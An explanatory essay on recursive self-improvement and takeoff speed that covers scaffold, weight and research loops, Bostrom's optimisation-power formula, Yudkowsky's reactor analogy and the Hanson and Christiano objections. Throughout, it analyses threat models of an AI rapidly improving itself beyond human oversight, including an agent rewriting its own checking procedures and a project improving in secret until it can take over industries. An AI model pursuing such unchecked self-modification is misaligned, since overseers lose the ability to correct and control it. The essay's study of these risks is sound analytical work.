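# Recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff: do scaffolding and prompt optimisation reopen the loop?

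## What do recursive self-improvement, takeoff and scaffolding mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved system does the next round of improving. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. How long a takeoff would last depends partly on how long each round of improvement takes. Training a new large model takes weeks or months, while writing a new prompt (the instructions and other text that a model receives) takes seconds and changes what the system does immediately. Both can make an AI system better, so it is not obvious which of these times determines the speed of self-improvement.

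### Weights, prompts and scaffolds

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model. These are set in a training run, in which the model predicts the next piece of a text and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this step over trillions of words on thousands of chips. Fine-tuning is a shorter training run that adjusts the weights of a finished model using a smaller body of data, such as examples of good computer code. Retraining means training a new model from scratch, which is usually necessary when the improvement is to the model's design. Inference is the ordinary use of a trained model to answer prompts, which leaves its weights unchanged.

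A model by itself cannot open a file or run a program. Suppose the export button on a website stops working and the owner gives the bug report to a coding agent. A control program puts the report into a prompt, with standing instructions and a list of commands the model may use. The model outputs a search command. The control program runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. After a few more rounds, the model outputs a change to the code. The control program applies the change and runs the website's tests, and one fails. The control program puts the error message into the next prompt, and the model outputs a second change. This time all the tests pass, and the control program stops. SWE-bench, a standard test of coding ability, sets tasks of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) explains that the benchmark supplies real codebases and real bug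 reports, and that a repair must pass the project's own tests.

Everything in this example apart from the model is part of the scaffold, which researchers often call a harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the scaffold to distinguish agents from models. It defines a model as an agent when the model runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once.

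Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold, which has four parts, Σ = (p, m, T, g). In the example, p is the standing instructions, m is the notes the agent keeps from earlier repairs, T is the set of tools for searching, editing and testing, and g is the control program that decides when to call the model and when to stop.

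The log of the repair belongs to neither θ nor Σ. Ren, Chen and colleagues treat it as a temporary state that disappears when the task ends, and this affects what counts as improvement. The agent's second attempt at the export button was better than its first, but tomorrow the same agent will start from the same θ and Σ and may well repeat the mistake. The same would be true if it had produced ten candidate repairs and kept the one that passed the tests. Researchers call this test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on a task while the model is in use.

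*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) has terms for these differences. "Local improvement" is a better second attempt that changes nothing for later tasks. "Persistent system adaptation" keeps a change for later tasks, as when the agent saves a note about how the website's files are laid out. "Recursive development" changes the procedures that generate, judge or accept future changes. An agent would do this if it rewrote the part of its own control program that proposes and checks edits.

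### Three loops and their cycle times

When an AI agent fixes a bug, the fix can feed back into AI systems through three kinds of loop. In a scaffold loop, the agent fixes a bug in its own search tool. In a weight loop, the record of the repair becomes training data for the agent's model. In a research loop, the agent fixes a bug in the software a laboratory uses to train its next model. Each loop has its own cycle time, which is the time between finding an improvement and having the improved system at work on the next one.

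In the scaffold loop, only Σ changes. The agent tries to fix a batch of bugs, and a model then reads the logs for failures and edits the agent's code or instructions in response. For example, it might find that the search tool returns so many results that the agent often edits the wrong file, and write a better search tool. The coding agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) works this way. Its Σ is an ordinary repository of source code and its θ never changes, so the agent can work on itself much as it works on other software. Prompt optimisation is a narrower search that changes only the instructions and examples in p. It becomes a self-improvement loop only if the improved system runs the next search.

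Writing such an edit takes minutes at most, but finding out whether it helps can take much longer. Ren, Rong and colleagues point out that testing M candidate agents on N tasks requires M × N runs, so ten candidates and sixty bugs require 600 repairs. If each repair takes ten minutes (an assumed figure), that is 100 hours in sequence, or about ten minutes with enough hardware to run all 600 at once. A careful developer would also test the winner on held-out tasks, to check that the edit helps with bugs that weren't used to choose it. Each cycle of the scaffold loop therefore takes from minutes to a few days, depending mainly on how long testing takes.

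The weight loop changes the model's weights, θ, using data that the system itself produces. The agent tries to fix thousands of bugs, and tests show which repairs worked. A training algorithm then uses the transcripts and test results as feedback, shifting the weights so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. Ren, Chen and colleagues describe changes to the weights as slower, more expensive and more stable than changes to the scaffold, and as affecting the model's behaviour as a whole. They don't say how long either kind of change takes, but a reasonable guess for weight changes is hours for a small model on a narrow task and weeks for a large one.

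A system can run both loops. *SIA* (2026) describes a supervising program, the Feedback-Agent, that sometimes edits a worker agent's scaffold while the weights stay fixed, and sometimes trains the worker's model.

In the research loop, AI systems help design and build a more capable successor by writing training code, running experiments and looking for better algorithms. Anthropic divides this work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). The company reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, while people were still better at choosing which problems to work on. The loop is therefore already running, with people still involved. Each cycle takes months because the successor must be trained and tested before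 it can contribute. Some gains arrive sooner, such as a fix to the training software that speeds up the laboratory's work the same day, but such a fix does not make the current model more capable.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how cycle time affects the speed of self-improvement. The model covers the whole research system, including the human researchers and the computers, and it contains a delay τ (tau) before a gain in capability raises research productivity. It defines a reproduction number R as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small gain grows from one cycle to the next. More computing power or more researchers can speed up this growth, but its rate cannot exceed ln R / τ, so a gain needs at least τ × ln 2 / ln R to double. If R is 1.5, a value picked only for illustration,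 doubling takes at least ten months with a delay of six months, but could take less than two days with a delay of one day.

A short cycle looks decisive in that comparison because the comparison makes the large assumption that R is the same in both cases. A scaffold edit may produce results within the hour and still add little, or useful edits may run out after a few rounds. If they run out, R falls below 1 and the short cycle makes no difference, because cycle time only limits how fast improvement can go. Burtsev's model allows for this, since R can start above 1 and drop as research opportunities become harder to exploit.

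### Competing meanings of recursive self-improvement

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising, and perhaps coining, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in writings of 2001 and 2008. Those writings extended the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of this and related terms from Good onwards. Most of the terms appear only once in the collection. "Recursive self-improvement" is among the few that caught on, but people use it to mean different things.

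Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, classified the ways people use the term "recursive self-improvement" in a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. They found that everyone has in mind some feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, but people disagree about how much.

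The loosest usage covers any such feedback. Whitfill and Cunningham attribute it to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the discussion forum LessWrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2026) also used the phrase this way, for AI that contributes to speeding up AI research. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but so has the recursive improvement of many other technologies, including computers, which have helped to design new computers for decades.

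A stricter definition of recursive self-improvement requires feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert sets out three conditions in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). The loop must be closed, so that models keep producing further models. Each model must yield bigger improvements than the last. And the loop must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert accepts that models now contribute to their own development but denies that the loop meets these conditions, so he prefers the word "lossy".

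Others reserve "recursive self-improvement" for full autonomy. *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, uses it to mean an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says no such system exists yet. Clark has also used the phrase more broadly. Cunningham quotes him in June 2026 distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which a system autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-up compounds.

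Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and drew another distinction, between "bounded self-refinement", where a system improves against a fixed outside standard such as a test suite, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, where the system also changes the standard or the process it uses to improve. Nearly all of the papers describe bounded self-refinement. Most of them use an automatic signal to evaluate each change and have people audit the results. The distinction is useful because a coding agent that gets better at passing a fixed set of tests may be improving at little else.

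Recursive self-improvement here means that an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved system does the next round. This is narrower than "any feedback" because the improved system must become the improver. The definition doesn't specify how strong the feedback is or how much humans help. A coding agent that edits its own scaffold qualifies if the edited version makes the next edits. The worker agent in *SIA* is a doubtful case because the Feedback-Agent that improves it runs on a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in all the experiments, and that model's weights stay the same as the worker gets better.

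Cunningham and colleagues avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They distinguish this from the automation of research, because AI could do all the work of human researchers and progress might still slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find. A "software intelligence explosion" is accelerating progress from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of hardware. "Intelligence explosion" without the qualifier is Good's phrase for machines designing ever better machines. Cunningham and colleagues give it a strict mathematical meaning, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, but most authors use it more loosely.

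### How fast is a fast takeoff?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard ranges in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His clock starts when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and stops when a machine is radically superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the ranges as follows:

| Takeoff | Duration in Bostrom's usage |
|---|---|
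| Slow | decades or centuries |
| Moderate | months or years |
| Fast | minutes to days |

Bostrom also defines the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own actions, rather than people's work, mainly drive its further improvement. The crossover is a matter of degree and does not require full autonomy.

Later authors define these terms differently. The LessWrong entry *ai takeoff* defines a "hard" takeoff as one lasting minutes, days or months, which includes part of what Bostrom calls moderate. Recent forecasts often describe a takeoff of months as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2018 definition appears in Cunningham's collection, measures takeoff by its effect on the economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Two people can therefore agree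 on every event in a forecast but disagree about whether the takeoff is fast.

Bostrom's ranges are the most convenient for the puzzle of the two clocks because they use the same units as cycle times. A three-day takeoff is shorter than a single training run for a large model, but a scaffold loop with a one-hour cycle would complete 72 rounds in that time, all with the same θ.

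## Why did Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect self-improvement to be fast?

The classic argument for a fast takeoff is that recursive self-improvement would accelerate once a machine could do AI research without waiting for people. I. J. Good made this argument in the 1960s, Yudkowsky recast it as a question about rates of return, and Bostrom wrote a formula for it. All three wrote before large language models existed.

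### Good's argument and its missing premise

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

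The first step follows from the definition, since a machine that is better than people at everything is better than people at designing machines. But it doesn't follow that each new machine is much better than the last. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and every later one adds half as much as the one before. Each machine can then keep designing a better one forever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

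The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and treats it as an open question, asking how much ability an AI gains from the effort it puts into improving itself, and how soon.

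Yudkowsky also thinks self-improvement could start from a much lower level than Good assumed. He calls the starting point a "seed AI", an AI built to understand and improve its own design, which could begin well below human level. A program with poor general intelligence might still be an exceptional programmer, as chess programs are exceptional at chess, and might improve itself from there.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

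People have always used the results of thinking to help them think. Writing, science and computers each made later discoveries easier, but people could not use these gains to improve the brain itself, which stayed much the same. An AI could use its gains to get the equivalent of a better brain, by improving its algorithms or running on more hardware. Yudkowsky calls the further gains from doing this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

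Yudkowsky explains why the size of the yield matters by describing the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies down unless neutrons come from outside. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Fermi's team raised k by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. At first the neutron count rose after each pull and then levelled off. After the last pull it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

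At that point k was 1.0006, so the neutron population needed about 1,155 generations to double. It was doubling every two minutes, which means each generation took roughly a tenth of a second. The generations were this long because about 0.6% of the neutrons in such a reaction are "delayed", meaning they come from the later decay of fission products. Without the delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died down. If the prompt neutrons, which appear immediately, had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. That is about 1,200 times faster at the same k, because each generation is shorter.

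Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. The reactor is a simple process that shows the two quantities that matter, the return on each round and the time a round takes. These correspond to the reproduction number and the delay in Burtsev's model. Yudkowsky uses them to describe three possible futures.

- **An intelligence fizzle (k below 1).** Returns on effort might be logarithmic, because most search problems get exponentially harder. If an AI invests 1,000 units of work and gets back the natural logarithm, it gains about 6.91 units. If it adds these to the original 1,000 and invests again, it gets 6.91 units again, to two decimal places. Reinvestment adds almost nothing.
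- **An intelligence combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI speeds up growth in the way earlier technologies did, through a whole economy of people and machines. No single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress.
- **An intelligence explosion (prompt k far above 1).** An AI gets large returns from improvements it can make quickly, such as rewriting its software or renting more computers.

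Yudkowsky considers the explosion most likely. He expects an AI to favour quick improvements because they compound. A return of 0.1% an hour, if it remained available, would multiply an investment about 6,300 times in a year, far more than a hundredfold return over the same period. He therefore expects an AI to rewrite its code long before it builds a chip factory. He accepts that changes to the code would eventually reach a limit, but thinks the AI could by then be capable enough to use slower, more powerful methods.

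His claim about duration is less specific than the popular version. He writes that going from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take "months or years, or days or seconds". A takeoff within days is one of these possibilities, but the argument for reinvestment does not favour it over the others.

### Bostrom's formula and two worked cases

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the problem into effort and difficulty. *Superintelligence 6* gives his formula as:

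rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. The formula is true by definition, so the speed of takeoff depends on how the two quantities change.

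With I for intelligence, O for optimisation power and ρ (rho) for recalcitrance, dI/dt = O/ρ. Suppose the system has passed the crossover and does all the work of improving itself, so its optimisation power equals its intelligence (O = I). Suppose also that I starts at 1, with units chosen so that it initially grows at 100% a year.

If recalcitrance is constant at ρ = 1, the formula becomes dI/dt = I, and the solution is I = eᵗ, with t in years. This is exponential growth, with a doubling every 8.3 months for as long as the conditions hold.

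If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, with ρ = 1/I, then a system that is twice as smart is also twice as easy to improve. The formula becomes dI/dt = I², and its solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches one year. The first doubling takes six months, the next takes three, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Real growth would stop at some physical limit, so the formula must stop holding by that date.

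The table shows the time needed to reach several levels of ability in these two cases and in a third, where recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence (ρ = I), which makes growth linear.

| Ability (start = 1) | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| 4 | 16.6 months | 9 months | 3 years |
| 8 | 25 months | 10.5 months | 7 years |
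| 1,024 | 6.9 years | just under 12 months | 1,023 years |

All three systems improve themselves without human help, and they start at the same speed. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much harder or easier improvement gets as they improve.

Yudkowsky gives an example with the same pattern as falling recalcitrance. If human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, engineers who run on those computers should need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second and 4.5 for the third, so that speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He uses the example to show what happens when a process's output speeds up the process itself. He doesn't believe an intelligence explosion would happen this way, since he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips.

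Even falling recalcitrance doesn't produce a takeoff within days unless improvement is already very fast at the start. Recursion makes later rounds of improvement faster than the first ones, so something else has to account for the initial speed. With falling recalcitrance, the time to the explosion is 1 divided by the initial growth rate. An initial rate of 100% a year gives a takeoff of one year, which Bostrom would call moderate. For a takeoff of three days, ability would have to be growing by a third per day at the start.

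Bostrom has two reasons to expect a rapid start. He thinks optimisation power would increase once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and researchers, and that it would increase further after the crossover. He also thinks recalcitrance might be low. A single missing insight might be holding back a system that is otherwise ready. There might also be an overhang, a stock of resources that an AI could suddenly start to use. A project might multiply its hardware by buying more computers, or an AI that had just learned to read well might quickly absorb the whole internet. Bostrom concludes that takeoff would probably be fast or moderate, which in his terms means anything from minutes to years, but he can't rule out a slow one.

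*Superintelligence 6* lists the premises of this argument and finds them unconvincing. The weakest is the step from more investment to a crossover, since a project can attract plenty of money and still depend on the rest of the world for most of its improvement. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is negligible, and Google would have to automate far more of its own work before it mattered.

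More money may not bring faster progress. The guide compares public funding for renewable energy with measures of progress in the technology and finds surprisingly little relationship between them. The funding rose steeply around 1980. This is one example, and the author chose it for convenience, but Bostrom's chapter offers little evidence that more funding does speed up progress.

A commenter on the guide pointed out a different problem with the overhangs, which is that a developer would probably use cheap hardware and free text on the way to human-level AI, so these resources wouldn't still be unused when it arrived. Another commenter replied that an AI might suddenly become able to use resources that had been useless to it, but added that someone would then have to explain why. The objection turned out to be right about text, since large language models learned from much of the internet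 long before anyone could call them superintelligent.

### Evidence from evolution and chess

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection is slow and can't plan ahead. A mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Yet natural selection didn't need ten times as long to produce *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus* as it had needed to produce *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more effort than the last, the fossil record should show a slowdown, and Yudkowsky sees no sign of one.

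Brain size is part of the same argument. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, a mutation that made the brain more efficient would have led to a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better brain "algorithms" must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky then imagines the brain taking over the role of natural selection. Natural selection produced steady gains under constant pressure, so he argues that gains should accelerate when each one also improves the designer.

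One difficulty is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger once our ancestors were competing mainly through intelligence, so the later gains may have required more selection than they appear to. Yudkowsky replies that returns can't have fallen very far, because a mutation with a tiny benefit usually disappears before it can spread. A more serious difficulty is that much of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from language, which lets millions of people accumulate knowledge over centuries. An AI can't gain this advantage a second time. Yudkowsky agrees that there may have been one-time gains of this kind but doubts that they are all in the past. For example, an AI could copy a skill directly from one system to another, which people can't do.

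The fossil record is reasonable evidence against a general law of steeply diminishing returns up to human-level intelligence. It is weak evidence about what happens above that level, because evolution has not produced anything more intelligent than humans. It also cannot help decide between a takeoff of days and one of years, because each step it records took more than a million years.

Chess programs provide a cleaner comparison. By Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an Elo rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. With that lead of about 500 points, Rybka should score about 95% against Deep Blue while using a fifth of the computing power. The gain came from better software, the kind of improvement an AI could make without waiting for new chips.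 Less favourably for fast self-improvement, Yudkowsky also reports that exponentially more computing power brings an unchanged chess program only a linear gain in rating.

Human programmers took about a decade to get from Deep Blue to Rybka, and the improved program couldn't help them because playing chess well is no use for writing chess programs. Chess therefore shows that software can improve greatly in one narrow field, but it doesn't test whether such gains help produce further gains.

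The case for a short timescale rests mostly on the speed of computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, and Yudkowsky calculates that physics would allow thinking at least a million times faster than ours. A mind at that speed would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Some research can't go this fast because it depends on telescopes, particle accelerators or other slow equipment. Yudkowsky accepts that this could prevent an intelligence explosion, much as "delayed neutrons" keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

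Yudkowsky doubts that the delay would be long. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking limits them more than equipment does. He also expected that an AI able to predict protein structures would order custom proteins by email and soon build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, and no such technology has followed. This suggests that turning a solved intellectual problem into physical power takes longer than he supposed, though it doesn't refute him, because designing working molecular machines is harder than predicting structures.

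### Hanson and Christiano's objections

The economist Robin Hanson argued that improvement usually comes from too many places for one self-improving system to get far ahead of the rest. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the set further, and continue in secret until it can take over most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

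Hanson's closest real example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them. It then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. In Hanson's view, an effective tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

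Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. To him, the important factor is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to it, and Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged. An AI that improved its own reasoning would be changing the part of the process that Engelbart couldn't.

Yudkowsky also questions how efficient large communities are. In 1999 Kasparov took 62 moves to beat a "World Team" at chess. The team chose its moves by vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. Yudkowsky thinks large groups of people think together badly because they can only exchange words, while AI systems might exchange skills directly. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the example considerably.

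Hanson also argued from history. He counted about four moments when growth moved to a much faster mode, with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. On this pattern, the next mode would have a doubling time of a week to a month. Yudkowsky objected that forecasters choose different patterns and get different answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the growth of computing power, while one sceptic classed the whole idea with prophecies about a new world, all of which have failed. Yudkowsky preferred to model the causes of growth, since a pattern produced by human brains may not hold once those brains change. Hanson distrusted such models because nobody had tested their abstractions on anything familiar.

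Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about speed than about whether one project could leave everyone else behind. An economy that doubled every month would be transformed within a year. Yudkowsky accepted that shared knowledge helps those who are behind to catch up, which is how China's economy could grow by 8% a year while Australia's grew by 3%. He expected AI to be more like the evolution of humans, whose genetic improvements never reached chimpanzees. But Hanson's point about small insights does affect speed. If a better AI needs thousands of small improvements, many of which become visible only when people use the system for real work, a single program can't find them all in an afternoon.

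Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued more directly against a sudden takeoff. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. Before an AI that is extremely good at improving itself, there should be one that is fairly good at it, and before that a mediocre one. Christiano argues that these weaker systems would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the system that follows. The powerful AI would then arrive in a world that was already changing quickly, and it would have only a small advantage over its predecessors.

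One possible reply is that a small increase in a reactor's k, from 0.99 to 1.01, turns a reaction that dies down into one that grows without limit. Yudkowsky predicted in 2013 that a self-improving AI would similarly either get stuck without outside help or break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow range between them. Weaker self-improvers might arrive first and give little warning of that growth.

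However, the arithmetic of a reactor just below the threshold supports Christiano. Each neutron that enters from outside produces a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including itself, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. By analogy, an AI just short of sustaining its own improvement would multiply its developers' work a hundredfold, and they would almost certainly notice. They would be surprised only if k passed through this range very quickly, perhaps because of a single discovery. Yudkowsky thought such a discovery plausible, while Christiano's argument implies that it would be unusual, but neither had a measurement of k for any AI system.

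Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. World output would double in four years, compared with about fifteen when Yudkowsky was writing.

### Assumptions behind a takeoff within days

Arguments for the fastest self-improvement depend on short cycles as well as high returns. For software, this means assuming that an edit takes effect at once, that testing it takes little time and compute, and that the system's ability lies in code it can read.

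Bostrom's formula includes no delay, so every gain in intelligence immediately helps to produce the next. In the case with falling recalcitrance, the doubling from 512 to 1,024 takes less than nine hours. If each doubled system took a month to build before it could start work, no doubling could take less than a month, and intelligence would grow exponentially instead of becoming infinite at a finite date. An AI that rewrites a conventional program avoids this delay, because the new version can run as soon as the old one has written it.

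The system must also find out quickly whether an edit has helped. Suppose each successful edit improves ability by 1%, so that doubling takes about 70 edits. The doubling takes three days if each test lasts an hour, but 16 months if each test lasts a week. A chess program can test an edit quickly by playing thousands of short games against its previous version. Testing whether an AI has become better at research projects that last for months is much harder, unless success on some shorter task reliably predicts success on the long ones.

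Finally, the system must be able to find the source of its ability and understand it well enough to improve it. One of Yudkowsky's scenarios begins with a breakthrough that lets an AI "understand and redesign more of its own cognitive algorithms". This is plausible for a program like Deep Blue, whose engineers had written down how to search for moves and evaluate positions. A large language model can also read the code that runs it, but most of its ability is in its weights, and changing those usually takes a training run.

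## Why did large language models make a takeoff within days look unlikely?

Large language models made a takeoff within days look unlikely mainly because a model with a better design must be trained before it can do anything. People in online discussions in the early 2020s also objected that nobody can improve a model by editing its weights by hand, that human text may not teach a model to be much better than humans, and that large training runs are hard to hide. People often treat these objections as one, but some have held up much better than others.

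### Training time

If GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had discovered a better architecture for language models, someone would still have had to train a new model from scratch to use it. GPT-4 itself would have stayed as capable as before in the meantime. The new model could then have looked for the next architecture, but using that would have required another training run. If each run takes three months, four generations take a year, however quickly each model finds a better architecture. An AI could not pass through dozens of generations in a day, as the most extreme scenarios require.

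This argument holds only if real progress needs a new large model each time, and people who made it in 2023 recognised two ways it could fail. A model might learn to make targeted changes to its own weights without a training run, or the improvement might come from the software around the model. The usual example of the second was Auto-GPT, a program from the spring of 2023 that called GPT-4 in a loop and had it set its own next tasks. Auto-GPT often got stuck, and some people took this as evidence that language models wouldn't take off inside such a loop, although it was only one early program.

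The most common reply to the objection is that a better designer may be able to reduce training time. An AI that was better than people at designing AI would have a reason to design successors that trained faster, so the delay could shrink with each generation. There is now some evidence of AI systems doing this on a small scale. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an automated research loop that worked on nanochat, a project for training small language models. The loop ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements that transferred. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Schmid also describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates variations of a program, scores them automatically and keeps the best. It made one of the kernels (small, heavily used routines) used to train Google's Gemini models 23%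 faster.

These gains are small compared with what a takeoff within days would need. The nanochat loop cut training time by 11%. Six cuts of that size would halve the time, but shortening a 90-day run to one day would take about 39, and later cuts may be harder to find. A faster kernel shortens only the part of the run that uses it. If we assume that part is a tenth of the total, a 23% speed-up saves about 2% of the run. Developers can also use the savings to train a larger model instead of shortening the run, which adds capability but doesn't reduce the delay.

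Another reply is that AI systems could do a lot of thinking while they wait for a training run to finish. Language models already produce text faster than people speak. With specialised chips, a model only as intelligent as a good human researcher might do theoretical research tens or hundreds of times as fast as a person. At 100 times human speed, each copy of the model could do 25 years of theory during a three-month training run, and the copies could share their results.

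This is a strong reply, but it depends on how much of AI research is theory. Researchers usually test whether a change to the training method helps by training models with it, often a series of small ones. Twenty-five years of theory and three months of experiments might therefore produce a great many untested ideas. Fast thinking could make each generation a much bigger step than the one before, but it would do less to shorten the time between generations.

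The delay also matters less if many improvements don't need a full training run. A laboratory could train a large model occasionally and fine-tune it many times in between, taking hours or days each time. On the evidence available in 2023, though, fine-tuning mostly brought out abilities that a model already had, or added narrow ones. Improving a model's general capability seemed to need about as much data as the original training.

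The objection also does not cover how large a jump in capability one training run can produce. A new model could in principle be dangerous on the day its training ends, even if it had never improved itself.

### Weights that nobody can edit by hand

Yudkowsky's seed AI would understand its own source code and rewrite it. GPT-4 fit this description poorly because training had set its weights, which have no labelled parts that a programmer could replace. Even small networks are hard to translate into code. One can be trained to recognise handwritten digits very accurately, yet programmers don't know how to write rules that do the job as well. A large model looking for an inefficient part of its own reasoning would have to find it among hundreds of billions of numbers.

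*What are the arguments for/against FOOM?* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff), a forum question from 2023, suggests that a model that understood itself well enough to alter individual nodes and expect an improvement would probably already be close to superintelligent. In that case, editing its own weights couldn't explain how it became superintelligent.

This is plausible, but abilities can develop unevenly. Like a seed AI that is exceptional only at programming, a model might be exceptional only at interpreting neural networks. It might not share people's difficulty in picturing spaces with billions of dimensions. It would still need to test its theories about the weights, probably through many computationally intensive experiments, so this route would not be instant either.

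A better reply is that weights resemble compiled code, the version of a program that a machine runs and that programmers rarely edit directly. To improve a program, they change the source code and compile it again. For a language model, the source code includes the prompts and the code that defines the architecture, collects the training data, runs the training and uses the finished network. All of this is text, which a model can read and rewrite.

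Comparing training to compiling answers the objection that a model's weights are opaque, since a model doesn't have to understand its weights to improve the process that produces them. But a conventional program compiles in minutes, while training a large language model takes far longer. Only changes to the code and prompts that use the finished network avoid a new training run.

### Human text as a ceiling

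Early language models learned to predict text written almost entirely by people. A larger model predicts that text more accurately, but this doesn't necessarily make it more capable than the people who wrote it. Given the first half of an average essay, a very large model should write an extremely convincing but equally average second half. It might also learn to produce in one pass the kind of article that takes a team weeks of drafting, which would be very useful, but the team could still have written that article. To go much further, the model would need examples of better thinking than any person has published.

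A model could write these examples itself, but one calculation suggests that each generation would take longer than the last. Suppose each new model is k times as capable as the last and needs k times as many weights. Under the usual scaling rule, it also needs k times as much training text. Each word of that text takes k times as much computation to produce, because it must come from a system k times as large, so the total computation rises by a factor of k². If computing power grows only k-fold between generations, each generation takes k times as long as the one before.

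If k = 2 and the first generation takes a year, the next three take two, four and eight years. This is the same pattern as rising recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula. The result depends heavily on the assumption about computing power, and the person who proposed the calculation admitted choosing that assumption to get an interesting answer. If better models led to much faster hardware, at least at first, the slowdown would come later or not at all.

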